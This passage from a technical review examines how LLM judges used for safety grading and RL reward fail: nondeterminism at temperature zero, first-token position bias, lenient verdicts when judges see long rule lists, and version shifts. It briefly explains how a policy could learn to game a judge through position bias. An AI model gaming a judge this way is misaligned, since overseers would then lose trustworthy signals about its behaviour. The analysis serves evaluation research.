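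*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used 450 calls to measure how temperature affected one judge. Repeated scores for the same answer had an average standard deviation of 1.01 at temperature 1.0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. The judge's mean scores ranked the answers equally well at all three settings, with a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the true order. This ranking result is weaker evidence about training, because the answers came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy and each mean combined five scores, whereas GRPO usually has one score for each of several similar answers.

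### Seven borderline items

Tamba then set the temperature to zero and tried other sampling settings, in 690 calls across two providers and three tiers of model. The flips became rarer, but 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still got different verdicts on different runs. This happened even when Tamba also set top_k to 1, which limits the model to its most probable token, so the provider probably wasn't just treating "zero" as a small positive temperature.

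The sample is small, and all seven items were close to the pass mark, so the result doesn't show how often an ordinary item would flip. The test may also have missed some instability. If the calls were spread evenly over the seven items and the seven test conditions, each combination got about 14 calls. An item that flips on 5% of calls would still produce 14 identical verdicts about half the time. But even one item with varying verdicts disproves the assumption that temperature zero makes a grader deterministic.

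*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two smaller Gemini models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each at temperature zero. The comparisons had not been selected for being close. The grader gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 prompts. On the other ten prompts, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time, for a disagreement rate of 6.4% across all 50. The overall winner was the same in every run, so the instability hardly matters to someone who only wants to know which model is better. It matters more when each verdict is used as a label in training data.

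In Yagubyan's test, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdicts on 7 of 29 tasks at temperature zero, and on one of them half of its verdicts went against the majority. Yagubyan attributes this to the provider's computing. But if the order of the answers varied here as it did in the main test, position bias could explain some of the changes.

### Why greedy decoding can still vary

The remaining variation comes from rounding, which makes the result of a long sum depend on the order of its terms. With three digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order can affect a verdict in three steps:

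1. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time.
2. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can do a whole sum alone. In a small batch some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and then add the partial results, which changes the order.
3. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits on each call, which is enough to change the verdict when "pass" and "fail" are nearly tied.

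When a judge reasons before giving its verdict, the top two candidates for any word can be almost equally likely, and a change in that one word may change the reasoning that follows.

This account comes from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab. The company showed that a GPU gets exactly the same result each time it repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, but that the result changes when the same row of numbers is part of a larger or smaller batch. The unpredictable order in which parallel cores finish their work, which many engineers had blamed, is therefore not the usual cause of the differing results.

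The company then asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 answers began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

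Tamba's graders ran on the providers' servers, where an outside user can't see the batch size. Batching is the most likely explanation for the flips, but a provider might have sent some calls to different hardware, which can also change the rounding.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) also found that safety judges changed their votes between runs at temperature zero. It argues that such a change may be harmless, because noise this small can only reverse a choice if the judge rates the two answers as about equally safe. This is reasonable when either answer would do, but less reassuring for a pass-or-fail test, where a near-tie means the judge can't tell whether the answer is acceptable.

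### The price of identical verdicts

The remedy is batch-invariant inference, which performs each sum in the same order regardless of the batch. It is slower because it gives up some of the optimizations that keep the GPU's cores busy. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, one GPU running Qwen3-8B took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short answers with ordinary software. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better attention routine took 42, which is 62% longer than the ordinary software. If a judge also took 62% longer, the 3,840 GPU-hours of grading in the Meta and Yale run would become about 6,200, assuming its GPUs were busy throughout.

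The slowdown can be greater on a server with mixed traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that handled 11 ordinary requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the speed fell to about 415. A training run that gives the judge its own server avoids slowing other requests, but the judge still has to use the slower routines.

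vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running open-weight models, now both offer a deterministic mode. In vLLM, a developer turns it on with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature as beta and warns that it may reduce speed, but the list of tested models includes gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge at Meta and Yale, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, the judge in CRAFT. LMSYS built SGLang's mode on Thinking Machines Lab's work.

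Neither mode is fully deterministic. *Vosti* (2026) calls a system deterministic only if its logits match to the last bit whenever the model, deployment, prompt and random number generator state are the same. Both vLLM and SGLang failed this test when the server's scheduling varied, for example in how it divided a long prompt into chunks or whether it reused stored computation for the beginning of a prompt. Such reuse is attractive for judges because grading requests usually begin with the same instructions. A mismatch in the logits changes a verdict only if there is a near-tie, so these modes should still remove many of the flips.

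Other approaches take less compute. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches to a fixed shape and keeps most of the fast routines. This works because most standard routines give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch has the same shape. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) instead reduces rounding by storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring numbers are 0.125 apart in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and about 0.000002 apart in the 32-bit format. Higher precision makes a flip much less likely, but it can't rule one out.

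With deterministic inference, a developer can get repeatable verdicts at temperatures above zero. vLLM's example uses a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed. A developer could ask a judge the same question with five different seeds and get five votes that may differ, and anyone with the same setup could reproduce all five. This would keep the accuracy that Haldar and Hockenmaier gained from voting, which a judge at temperature zero loses.

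Determinism can also help the policy. Many developers use one program to generate rollouts and another to train on them, and the two programs round differently. When Thinking Machines Lab ran reinforcement learning on mathematics problems without correcting for this difference, the reward collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly when the two programs produced identical numbers, but it also did with a standard statistical correction, so determinism was not the only solution.

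### Judges without a temperature setting

All these remedies assume that the developer controls how the judge runs, but developers increasingly lack that control over commercial models. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the temperature setting. Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5 says that any non-default temperature returns an error on Opus 4.7 and later models, and that temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier ones. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* says that the model's temperature must be 1.0 or unset, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting for the current models.

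OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* states that its service, which passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Opus 4.7. A grader whose code sets the temperature to zero will therefore run without an error to alert the developer, who may believe that the setting works.

A developer also can't turn off Fable 5.2's reasoning, only reduce it, so sampling can alter the reasoning as well as the verdict. The developer can still ask the same question several times or combine several judges. Two months before Tamba's paper, the task force at Japan AISI had listed using several evaluator models as a way to reduce randomness and the bias of any single model. Repetition is expensive, though. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a verdict with 1,000 of each costs about 5 cents, and 20 runs of one item cost almost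 a dollar.

### Reading the verdict from the first token

Another way to avoid sampling is to read the verdict from the judge's logits instead of having it write a reply. The software compares the logits of the permitted verdicts, such as "A" and "B", for the first token of the reply and picks the verdict with the higher logit. Constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the permitted verdicts, can have the same effect. Both methods are fast and always return a valid verdict, even when the judge would have begun its reply with something else.

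Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, compared this forced reading with the verdict the judge reached when it could write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 on a second attempt. They tested five judges with up to 8 billion parameters and asked each for exactly one character. On JudgeBench, the three Qwen3 judges would still have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, compared with less than 3% for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini.

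On the pairs where the judge was not ready to answer, the forced verdict mostly depended on which answer came first. The team showed the judge 924 such pairs in both orders. Swapping the answers reversed the forced verdict on 89.7% of them, compared with 47.5% for the written verdict. In 827 of the 829 forced-verdict reversals, the verdict favored whichever answer came first.

Small details of the prompt changed how often this happened. When the team labelled the answers "1" and "2" instead of "X" and "Y", the share of pairs on which Qwen3-8B began with a verdict rose from 51% to 68%. On LLMBar, a set of shorter comparisons, the share was 100% even with "X" and "Y". A developer therefore can't rely on a figure from someone else's test, but measuring the share takes only one pass through the model for each prompt and no human labels.

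A judge can also start with one verdict and end with the other after writing out its reasoning. This happened on up to 5.5% of the pairs where the first token was a valid verdict. As a compromise, the team suggests using the first token when it is a verdict and letting the judge write only when it is not. In their tests, this avoided 85.5% of the writing.

The forced reading changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in seven of the ten test conditions, although the largest difference was 6.7 points. Villuri and colleagues conclude that it misleads people who audit a judge much more than people who use one. That may be too optimistic for training. If a developer compares every rollout with a stored reference answer and always shows the rollout first, any rollout that leaves the judge undecided would usually win, and the policy could learn to write such rollouts. A test on a fixed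 set of answers could easily miss this exploitable false positive. Showing each pair in both orders would expose it, because the two verdicts would contradict each other.

Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale used expected scores, which also depend on token probabilities. The risk in their case is probably small, because their non-reasoning judges had learned to write only a score and their reasoning judges gave the score after the reasoning. The risk is greater for an off-the-shelf model that has only been told to answer with one character.

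### The same grader as a source of reward

A developer can use the code that grades a safety test to label training data or compute a reward. Microsoft's *Run a grader*, which documents the graders in its fine-tuning service, lists temperature and seed as optional settings in an object whose name begins with "EvalGrader". If a developer leaves them blank, the randomness of the reward depends on a default that someone else chose, as the grader's did in aisev.

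In a stored dataset, chance decides the borderline labels once, and some of them will change if the team rebuilds the dataset. In reinforcement learning, GRPO can turn these flips into large advantages. Suppose eight borderline rollouts are equally good and the judge passes each with a probability of 50%. In 99% of such groups, the judge passes some rollouts and fails others, so the policy is trained on differences in quality that don't exist. If the judge passes each rollout only 5% of the time, about a third of groups are still mixed. A single accidental pass among eight gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven others get −0.38 each. These random errors largely cancel over many groups, but they waste training steps.

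Inspect Evals is a collection of tests built on the UK AI Security Institute's software. Its *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* asks developers to document a grader's settings instead of hiding them in the code. For a training reward, the record would need to include the temperature, the seed, the serving software, the permitted verdict tokens and how the software reads them.

Tamba recommends that test software report how often the grader disagrees with itself, next to the scores. That rate is useful only if the verdicts can vary. With deterministic inference and a fixed seed, disagreement is zero even for an item on which "pass" leads "fail" by 0.02. To find such items, a developer has to check the probability of the verdict or repeat the question with different seeds.

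## Grading safety data against one rule or a whole rule list

Even a judge with fixed settings can change its verdict when the developer shows it more rules. Developers increasingly write down how a model should behave in documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which contain dozens of rules. A judge can check an answer against each rule in a separate call, with any broken rule counting as a violation, or read the whole list and give a single verdict. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found that the two procedures often disagree, although they should give the same verdict.

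In one test case, an exhausted parent wants a plain yes or no on whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The answer describes it as generally safe for short-term use, gives a typical dose of 0.5 to 3 mg, and recommends trying it for a few weeks. One of the rules is "Provide information without giving regulated advice". Given only this rule, Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation, because the answer gave specific doses and a personal recommendation about a child's medication. It found no violations when given all 57 rules. In that case, it assessed whether the dosing information was medical advice and identified that the answer did not urge the parent to ask a paediatrician, but rated this as at most a minor concern.

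Another answer told a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a drunker driver. When gpt-oss-120b, the reference judge in the Meta and Yale study, was given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, it discussed the case at length and found a violation. When it was given the full list of rules, it covered that rule in two short sentences and found no violation.

### How often the verdicts conflict

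The Princeton team tested six judges: Olmo-3-32B-Think, Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each judge graded answers from 500 conversations against a simplified Model Spec, with one line per rule and no ranking of the rules. A verdict of "yes, this is a violation" counted as 1, "unsure" as ½ and "no" as 0. The team called a judge inconsistent on an answer if

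$$Y_{\text{list}} \neq \max_i Y_i$$

where $Y_{\text{list}}$ is the verdict on the whole list and $Y_i$ is the verdict on rule $i$ in a separate call. The team made every call five times at temperature 1 and averaged the results.

With two randomly chosen rules, the judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of the answers. The rate rose as the list grew, reaching between 40% and 80% with all 57 rules.

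In one version of the test, the judges had to report a verdict on every rule in the same reply as the overall verdict, and the overall verdict almost always followed from the others. The conflict was with the verdicts from separate calls, so the judges must have applied the individual rules differently when given them together, rather than simply failing to take their own verdicts into account.

Depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when graded as part of the full list rather than alone, and the rate was almost always lower with the full list. Many of the largest drops were on style rules, such as "Be warm" and "Be creative", where leniency does little harm. But with the full list, all six judges were also less likely to find a violation of the rule against a model pursuing objectives it wasn't given.

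The difference in verdicts depends on how the developer builds the prompt, so one of the two procedures has a systematic error. A majority vote over repeated gradings against the full list would therefore mostly give the same lenient verdict.

### Which verdict is right

The study has no answer key, so "lenient" means only more lenient than the same judge's verdict on a single rule. That verdict may be too strict. A judge given only "Be creative" might fail a dry factual answer that it would pass if it were also given "Be clear and direct". Lawyers also read a provision in light of those around it, as Liao and colleagues point out, but they have explicit principles for doing so.

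Inconsistency also grows with list length partly because each added rule gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers on each rule, independently. It would flag 2% of acceptable answers at least once with two rules, and 44% with 57. Inconsistency would therefore grow with the list even if verdicts on the full list were always correct. This does not explain the lower violation rates for individual rules, since the team compared each rule with itself.

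Some evidence favours separate calls. Liao and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Pan and colleagues, in which judges assessed compliance with a rubric better when they checked each criterion in its own call.

The choice matters for training even though GRPO cancels out leniency that applies equally to every answer. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the melatonin question, four with a personal recommendation and four that send the parent to a doctor. If the judge fails the first four, they get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. If the judge is given the full list and passes all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about regulated advice from that prompt. Those verdicts would also label the four recommendations "acceptable" in a stored dataset. The team did not train a policy with either kind of verdict, so the size of this effect is unknown.

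### Prompts, training and clearer rules

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to go through the rules one by one. Without this instruction, Gemma usually examined only the rules that seemed most likely to have been broken, while Olmo and gpt-oss-120b usually listed every rule but sometimes focused on one and neglected the rest. The team tried one prompt that encouraged a verdict on each rule and another that required one in a fixed format. The required format made three judges more consistent and two less so. Adding the Model Spec's ranking of its rules, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to guidelines, had similarly mixed results.

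| Change to the prompt | More consistent | Less consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Required verdict on every rule | Olmo, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.6 Luna | Muse-Glimmer, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Ranking of the rules | Gemma, gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.6 Luna | Muse-Glimmer, Claude Haiku 5.5 |

A judge could justifiably excuse a breach of a minor rule when a higher-ranked rule overrides it. The team therefore also counted only the cases in which the judge missed a violation of a root rule or reported a violation that no single-rule verdict supported. By this count, every judge was still inconsistent on at least 20% of the answers.

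Training the judge worked better. The team used GRPO to train Gemma's verdicts on the full list to match what the untrained Gemma had concluded rule by rule:

1. The untrained model judged each rule separately, twice per answer. From these verdicts, the team estimated the probability that the combined verdict would be "yes", "unsure" or "no".
2. During training, Gemma judged the full list, and its reward was the estimated probability of the verdict it gave. A "no" earned little if the rule-by-rule verdicts almost always implied "yes".
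3. Gemma could also have earned a high reward by changing its mind about the individual rules. A penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged this.

On held-out answers, inconsistency fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Gemma changed 36.4% of its verdicts on the full list but only 3.7% of those on single rules. The average length of its reasoning about the list also rose from 1,600 tokens to 2,200.

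The training made one procedure agree with the other but didn't show which was right. If Gemma had been too strict when grading against single rules, it learned to be too strict with the whole list as well. Liao and colleagues say that training in the opposite direction would be equally valid and that developers should choose between them explicitly.

Clearer rules also helped. An earlier paper, *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), argued that legal systems have safeguards against ambiguous language, such as appeals, while alignment has nothing comparable. *Law-like Principles for Artificial Intelligence* measured the ambiguity of 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. For 20 of them, judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations.

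Liao and colleagues built on this approach with RuleForge, a program in which one model rewrites the rules to make them less ambiguous and another searches for conversations that the new rules still leave unclear. The team ran RuleForge ten times and tested the two best sets of rules. These sets made Gemma consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of held-out answers where it had been inconsistent, and the reverse happened on only 4.0%. Both sets had gained rules that state the order of priority among the other rules and list exceptions to them.

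This test used only one judge, Gemma, which had also rewritten the rules. The Model Spec's own ranking helped Gemma but made two other judges less consistent, so a developer can't assume that rules rewritten for one judge will work for another.

### The cost of separate checks

Checking $N$ rules separately takes $N$ calls per answer, while checking the full list at once takes one. Grading 500 answers five times against 57 rules therefore takes 142,500 calls with separate checks and 2,500 with the full list. The Meta and Yale run used 3,840 GPU-hours for grading. At 57 calls per rollout, that would rise to about 219,000 GPU-hours if each call took as long as it did in that run.

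Grading 57 rules separately would probably take more tokens than grading them all at once, even though each verdict can be shorter. The untrained Gemma wrote about 1,600 tokens of reasoning per list, so 57 separate verdicts would need to average about 28 tokens each to match that total. The judge also has to process the conversation again in every call, unless the server reuses its earlier computation.

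Measuring inconsistency is itself expensive because it requires all the separate calls. The study's experiments took about 2,770 GPU-hours and $985 in fees for commercial models. A developer could measure inconsistency on a sample before deciding how to grade the rest of the data.

Checking a few critical rules separately and the rest together would be cheaper. Five critical rules and one call for the other 52 would take six calls instead of 57. Many rules, such as the one on how to respond to audio testing, can't apply to most answers. Liao and colleagues did not test this arrangement, and their results with two rules suggest that even short lists cause some conflicts.

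### Vague criteria

A judge also has more room for interpretation when a single criterion is vague. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small models with simulated users. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, supplied the reward by predicting how a user would rate an answer from 1 to 10. It received the conversation and a short description of what the user wanted, such as a reason to justify drinking. This left much of the score to the judge's interpretation, including which writing style the user would like.

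A different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers for harm and for good conduct. In two of the three settings, these scores measured how strongly the answer encouraged problematic behaviour and how far it discouraged it. In the third, on politics, they measured how closely the answer followed the user's views and how far it stayed neutral.

The team then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat all three tasks on 3,300 answers. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two judges order every pair of answers the same way and 0 if they agree as often as they disagree.

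| Score | Original judge | Kendall's tau with Claude | Scores within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted user rating | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.438 | 11.6% |
| Harm | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.745 | 81.9% |
| Good conduct | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.609 | 15.9% |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.438 means that the judges put 72% of pairs in the same order, and 0.745 means 87%. The difference could come from the vague criterion or from the judges themselves, because the original judges were different models and Llama-3.1-8B may be a worse judge. But GPT-4.1-mini and Claude also agreed less on good conduct than on harm, so the criterion affects agreement even when the judges stay the same.

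The tau values may be too optimistic for GRPO because they cover answers to many different prompts, and answers to the same prompt are usually harder to tell apart.

Three people checked GPT-4.1-mini's harm scores on 150 answers. The model agreed with them (Krippendorff's alpha 0.786) almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.807), but it rated the advice as less harmful than they did. Nobody compared the predicted ratings with those of real users.

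To find out what the vague prompt had rewarded, the team looked at answers to users who wanted encouragement. In the therapy setting, the harm score explained only 5% of the variation in the reward. Adding simple features of the text, such as the number of questions and cautious phrases, raised this to 24%. Answers that included questions for the user tended to get a higher reward, while those that urged caution or recommended a professional tended to get a lower one. The researchers had deliberately simulated users with harmful wishes, so a normal safety judge would not behave this way. But the result illustrates how a judge given a vague criterion can reward features that a policy can easily learn to produce.

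### Reward models as filters for fine-tuning data

A scalar reward model has no written criterion and scores data by what it learned from its training pairs. Developers also use such models to select data for fine-tuning. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores identify data that keeps a model safe.

The team fine-tuned models on harmless data, such as medical questions and programming exercises, which can still weaken a model's safety training. Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 36.7% of a set of harmful questions disguised by jailbreaks before fine-tuning, and to 95.8% after fine-tuning on the medical data. The figure was 70.3% when another model first rearranged the medical answers into clear, itemised lists, a change intended to preserve their content. Across three datasets, three models and two sets of harmful questions, this reformatting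 led to safer models in 17 of 18 comparisons.

The reward models mostly scored the original answers higher than the reformatted ones. Across five models and three datasets, reformatting lowered more scores than it raised in 11 of the 15 combinations. URM gave a lower score to 86% of the reformatted medical answers. The clearest exception was InternLM2, which gave a higher score to 92% of them, although it scored lowest of the five on RewardBench.

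The scores were still somewhat useful. Llama-3 was always safer when the team fine-tuned it on the 4,000 highest-scoring medical examples than on the 4,000 lowest-scoring ones. But the five reward models selected different examples, and the fine-tuned model's safety varied with the reward model used.

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models often fail to reflect human preferences about safety. Their experiment doesn't quite show this, because it includes no human ratings of the two versions. The results do show that a high score is a poor guide to what a model will learn from an answer, since a reward model estimates only how good the answer is for the person who reads it. Regrading wouldn't reveal the problem, because these models always give the same answer the same score.

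### When violations are rare

Most answers from a well-trained model break no safety rule, so even a small rate of false alarms is a serious problem. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 breaks a rule, and the judge catches every violation but wrongly flags 2% of the other answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it correctly flags 100 and wrongly flags 1,998, so only 4.8% of its flags are right.

In general, if a share $b$ of answers breaks the rule, the judge catches a share $t$ of these, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of correct flags, called precision, is

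$$\text{precision} = \frac{bt}{bt + (1-b)f}$$

The next table assumes that the judge catches every violation.

| Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | Precision, 1 violation in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.8% | 33.6% | 84.7% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 50.3% | 91.7% |
| 0.1% | 50.0% | 91.0% | 99.1% |

This problem can't be seen from accuracy alone. The judge in the example grades 98% of all answers correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would grade 99.9% correctly.

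If a policy were trained on such verdicts in groups of eight answers, about 15% of the groups without a violation would contain a false flag, while fewer than 1% of all groups would contain a real violation. If the false flags tended to fall on one kind of answer, such as warm ones, training would push the policy away from that kind of answer far more often than away from violations.

Safety training often uses prompts meant to provoke violations, which makes a judge's flags much more likely to be correct. With 1 violation in 10 answers, about 85% of the same judge's flags would be correct. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge's precision on a set of jailbreaks will hold for ordinary conversations.

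### MagicSchool's false alarms

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem with the judges that monitor its products. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company reduced its false alarms. A flag sent an answer to a human analyst and did not change any model's weights. Over six months, the judges flagged about 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second language model could not confirm 94% of them.

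Each of the company's 21 evaluators looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student's crisis or praising poor work. The team made three kinds of changes:

- For most evaluators, the same judge now grades an answer up to five times, and the answer fails only if every verdict is a fail. The first pass ends the process, so most answers still need only about one call.
- The team chose a judge model for each evaluator separately, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
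- It softened many of the rubrics, so that a judge should fail only clear or pervasive problems. The old rubric for excessive praise failed an answer with three phrases of praise in a short span. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must also visibly displace the teaching.

On 2,482 synthetic test cases, total flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, so precision went from 0.6% to 48.9%. The evaluators also caught all 570 cases in a separate set of severe failures.

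These figures probably overstate what the company would see on new data, because the team tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases. The team also checked the two sets of flags differently, using fixed rules for part of the first set and human review for all of the second. Of the 43 correct flags, 30 concerned answers that were cut off or malformed. The other 19 evaluators, including all those for safety, produced 58 flags, of which 13 (22%) were correct.

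The team did not test each change separately, but its records suggest that the new rubrics helped most. In an early trial with three safety-critical evaluators, the team kept the rubrics fixed and required three fails instead of one for a flag. Flags fell by only about 40%. If the false flags had been random, at around 1% per call, requiring three fails would have removed nearly all of them, so most must have been systematic errors that the judge repeated.

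Requiring unanimity would be riskier in training. If the judge flags a violation on 70% of calls, a panel of three would flag it unanimously only 34% of the time and a panel of five only 17%, so the policy would usually go unpenalised. This weakness can't show up in the set of severe failures, because the team left out every borderline case.

Five further evaluators never became precise enough to use. Each had to check an answer against a long list of instructions that differed from one conversation to the next, and even the best versions flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases. This is compatible with the Princeton result that long lists make judges lenient, because Liao and colleagues compared each judge with its own verdicts on single rules. A judge can be more lenient with a long list than with single rules and still flag far too many answers. Rohlfs and colleagues now recommend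 choosing the most important instructions in advance and building a separate evaluator for each.

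## Replacing a judge with a newer version

MagicSchool chose a judge model for each evaluator and adjusted the rubric until it worked with that model. The rubric may not work with a newer version of the model, even if the prompt, rubric and pass mark stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, ran tests in October 2026 and found that newer judges are not simply stricter, contrary to a common assumption among developers.

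The researchers preregistered the study, fixing the prompts, settings and main analyses of each stage before they collected its scores. They compared three pairs of open-weight judges: Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, Gemma 3 and 4, and Mistral-Small 3.1 and 3.2. Model size stayed the same within the Qwen and Mistral pairs, but Gemma grew from 27 to 31 billion parameters. The judges scored a fixed pool of 348 machine-learning research proposals, based on conference submissions that human reviewers had rated for soundness.

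### Three ways the scores can change

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for a text $x$ as

$$s(x) = g\big(w_1 z_1(x) + w_2 z_2(x) + \dots + b\big)$$

where each $z$ is the judge's assessment on one criterion, each $w$ is the weight of that criterion, and $b$ is a constant. The function $g$ converts the total into a score and never reverses the order of two totals. A new version can change the constant, the weights or the slope of $g$.

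Suppose a judge scores answers for helpfulness and caution, and the old version averages the two scores. The last three columns show what a new version might do.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Caution | Old score | Shifted scale | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.75 | 7 |

With a shifted scale, every answer gains one point. C still scores highest, and GRPO would compute the same advantages as before. But a developer who keeps every answer with a score of at least 7 would now keep all three instead of none. The developer can recalibrate by working out a conversion from answers that both versions have scored. Here, the developer only has to raise the cut-off to 8.

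If the new version gives helpfulness three-quarters of the weight, A overtakes C, and B falls behind both. Recalibration can't reproduce these scores, because A and B both scored 6 under the old judge and now score 7 and 5. The developer has to rescore everything with the new judge or keep using the old one for everything.

When the new judge loses resolution, it gives all three answers a 7, and no conversion can recover the differences between them. The developer should not use the new judge for that task, at least until a different prompt restores the differences.

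### What happened to the three pairs

The next table gives results for the proposals outside the study's 48-proposal test set. Changes in the average are in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. The rerun rows show how much of the top 30% changed when the same version scored the proposals again.

| | Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | Gemma 3 → 4 | Mistral 3.1 → 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in average score | +0.33 SD | −0.11 SD | +0.45 SD |
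| Pairs of proposals with tied scores | 18% | 26% | 86% |
| Top 30% changed by the new version | 37% | 39% | 59% |
| Top 30% changed by a rerun of the old version | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Top 30% changed by a rerun of the new version | 29% | 11% | 3% |

The new version of Qwen differed mostly in scale, scoring more leniently than the old one. Its top 30% changed by 37% between versions, but reruns of a single version also changed it by 24% to 29%, so the upgrade itself accounts for only about ten percentage points of the change.

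The new version of Gemma ranked the proposals differently from the old one. Its average score was slightly lower, which could be due to chance, but it made larger changes in opposite directions at the two ends of the ranking. It was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. This was probably an improvement, because the new version's scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. A developer who kept the old Gemma for consistency would therefore probably have kept a worse judge.

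The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one. When it only had to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones (8.75 against 8.0 on average), which the old version had not done. The new judge could evidently tell the proposals apart, but its scores no longer reflected the difference. The many tied scores also explain why its results changed by only 3% on a rerun, since the software breaks ties the same way each time.

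The failure depended on the prompt and the material. Changing the temperature made no difference, but rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reduced the share of test proposals that received the most common score from about 90% to between 50% and 73%. When the same judge reviewed short Python programs, only 31% received the most common score. A developer therefore has to test a new version with the prompt it will use and the kind of data it will grade.

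After subtracting the changes seen in reruns, Zhang and Yang attribute 12 percentage points of the change in the top 30% to the new version for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. But the table implies about 22 for Gemma and 39 for Mistral. The paper must have counted the changes differently in the two places, and Mistral's scores have so many ties that the tie-breaking rule alone could make a large difference. For all three pairs, though, the rank correlation between the two versions was lower than between two runs of either version.

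The researchers tested whether the differences arise because the newer model has more information about the research. They gave both Qwen versions and both Gemma versions the same list of facts about each proposal, which narrowed the gap by only 0.06 SD. A list of irrelevant facts narrowed it at least as much.

Other upgrades did not change strictness in a consistent direction. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 on the same proposals, while DeepSeek's larger V4 model was more lenient than its smaller one. Newer versions are not reliably more accurate either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax's M2 models on pairs of answers, and none of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant change in accuracy.

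### When a pipeline keeps the best answers

Zhang and Yang did not train a model, so the effect of these changes on training has to be inferred. Suppose a developer has 1,000 graded answers and fine-tunes a policy on the best 300. If the answers behaved like the research proposals, switching to the newer version of the judge would replace 111 of the 300 answers for Qwen, 117 for Gemma and 177 for Mistral. Choosing 300 answers at random would replace about 210.

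With the new Mistral judge, 930 of the 1,000 answers would have the same score. Even if the other 70 all scored higher, at least 230 of the 300 places would go to tied answers, which the software would choose by an arbitrary rule such as file order. If the file were sorted by topic, most of the training data would come from the first few topics. A fixed cut-off would be no better, because it would keep nearly all the answers or nearly none.

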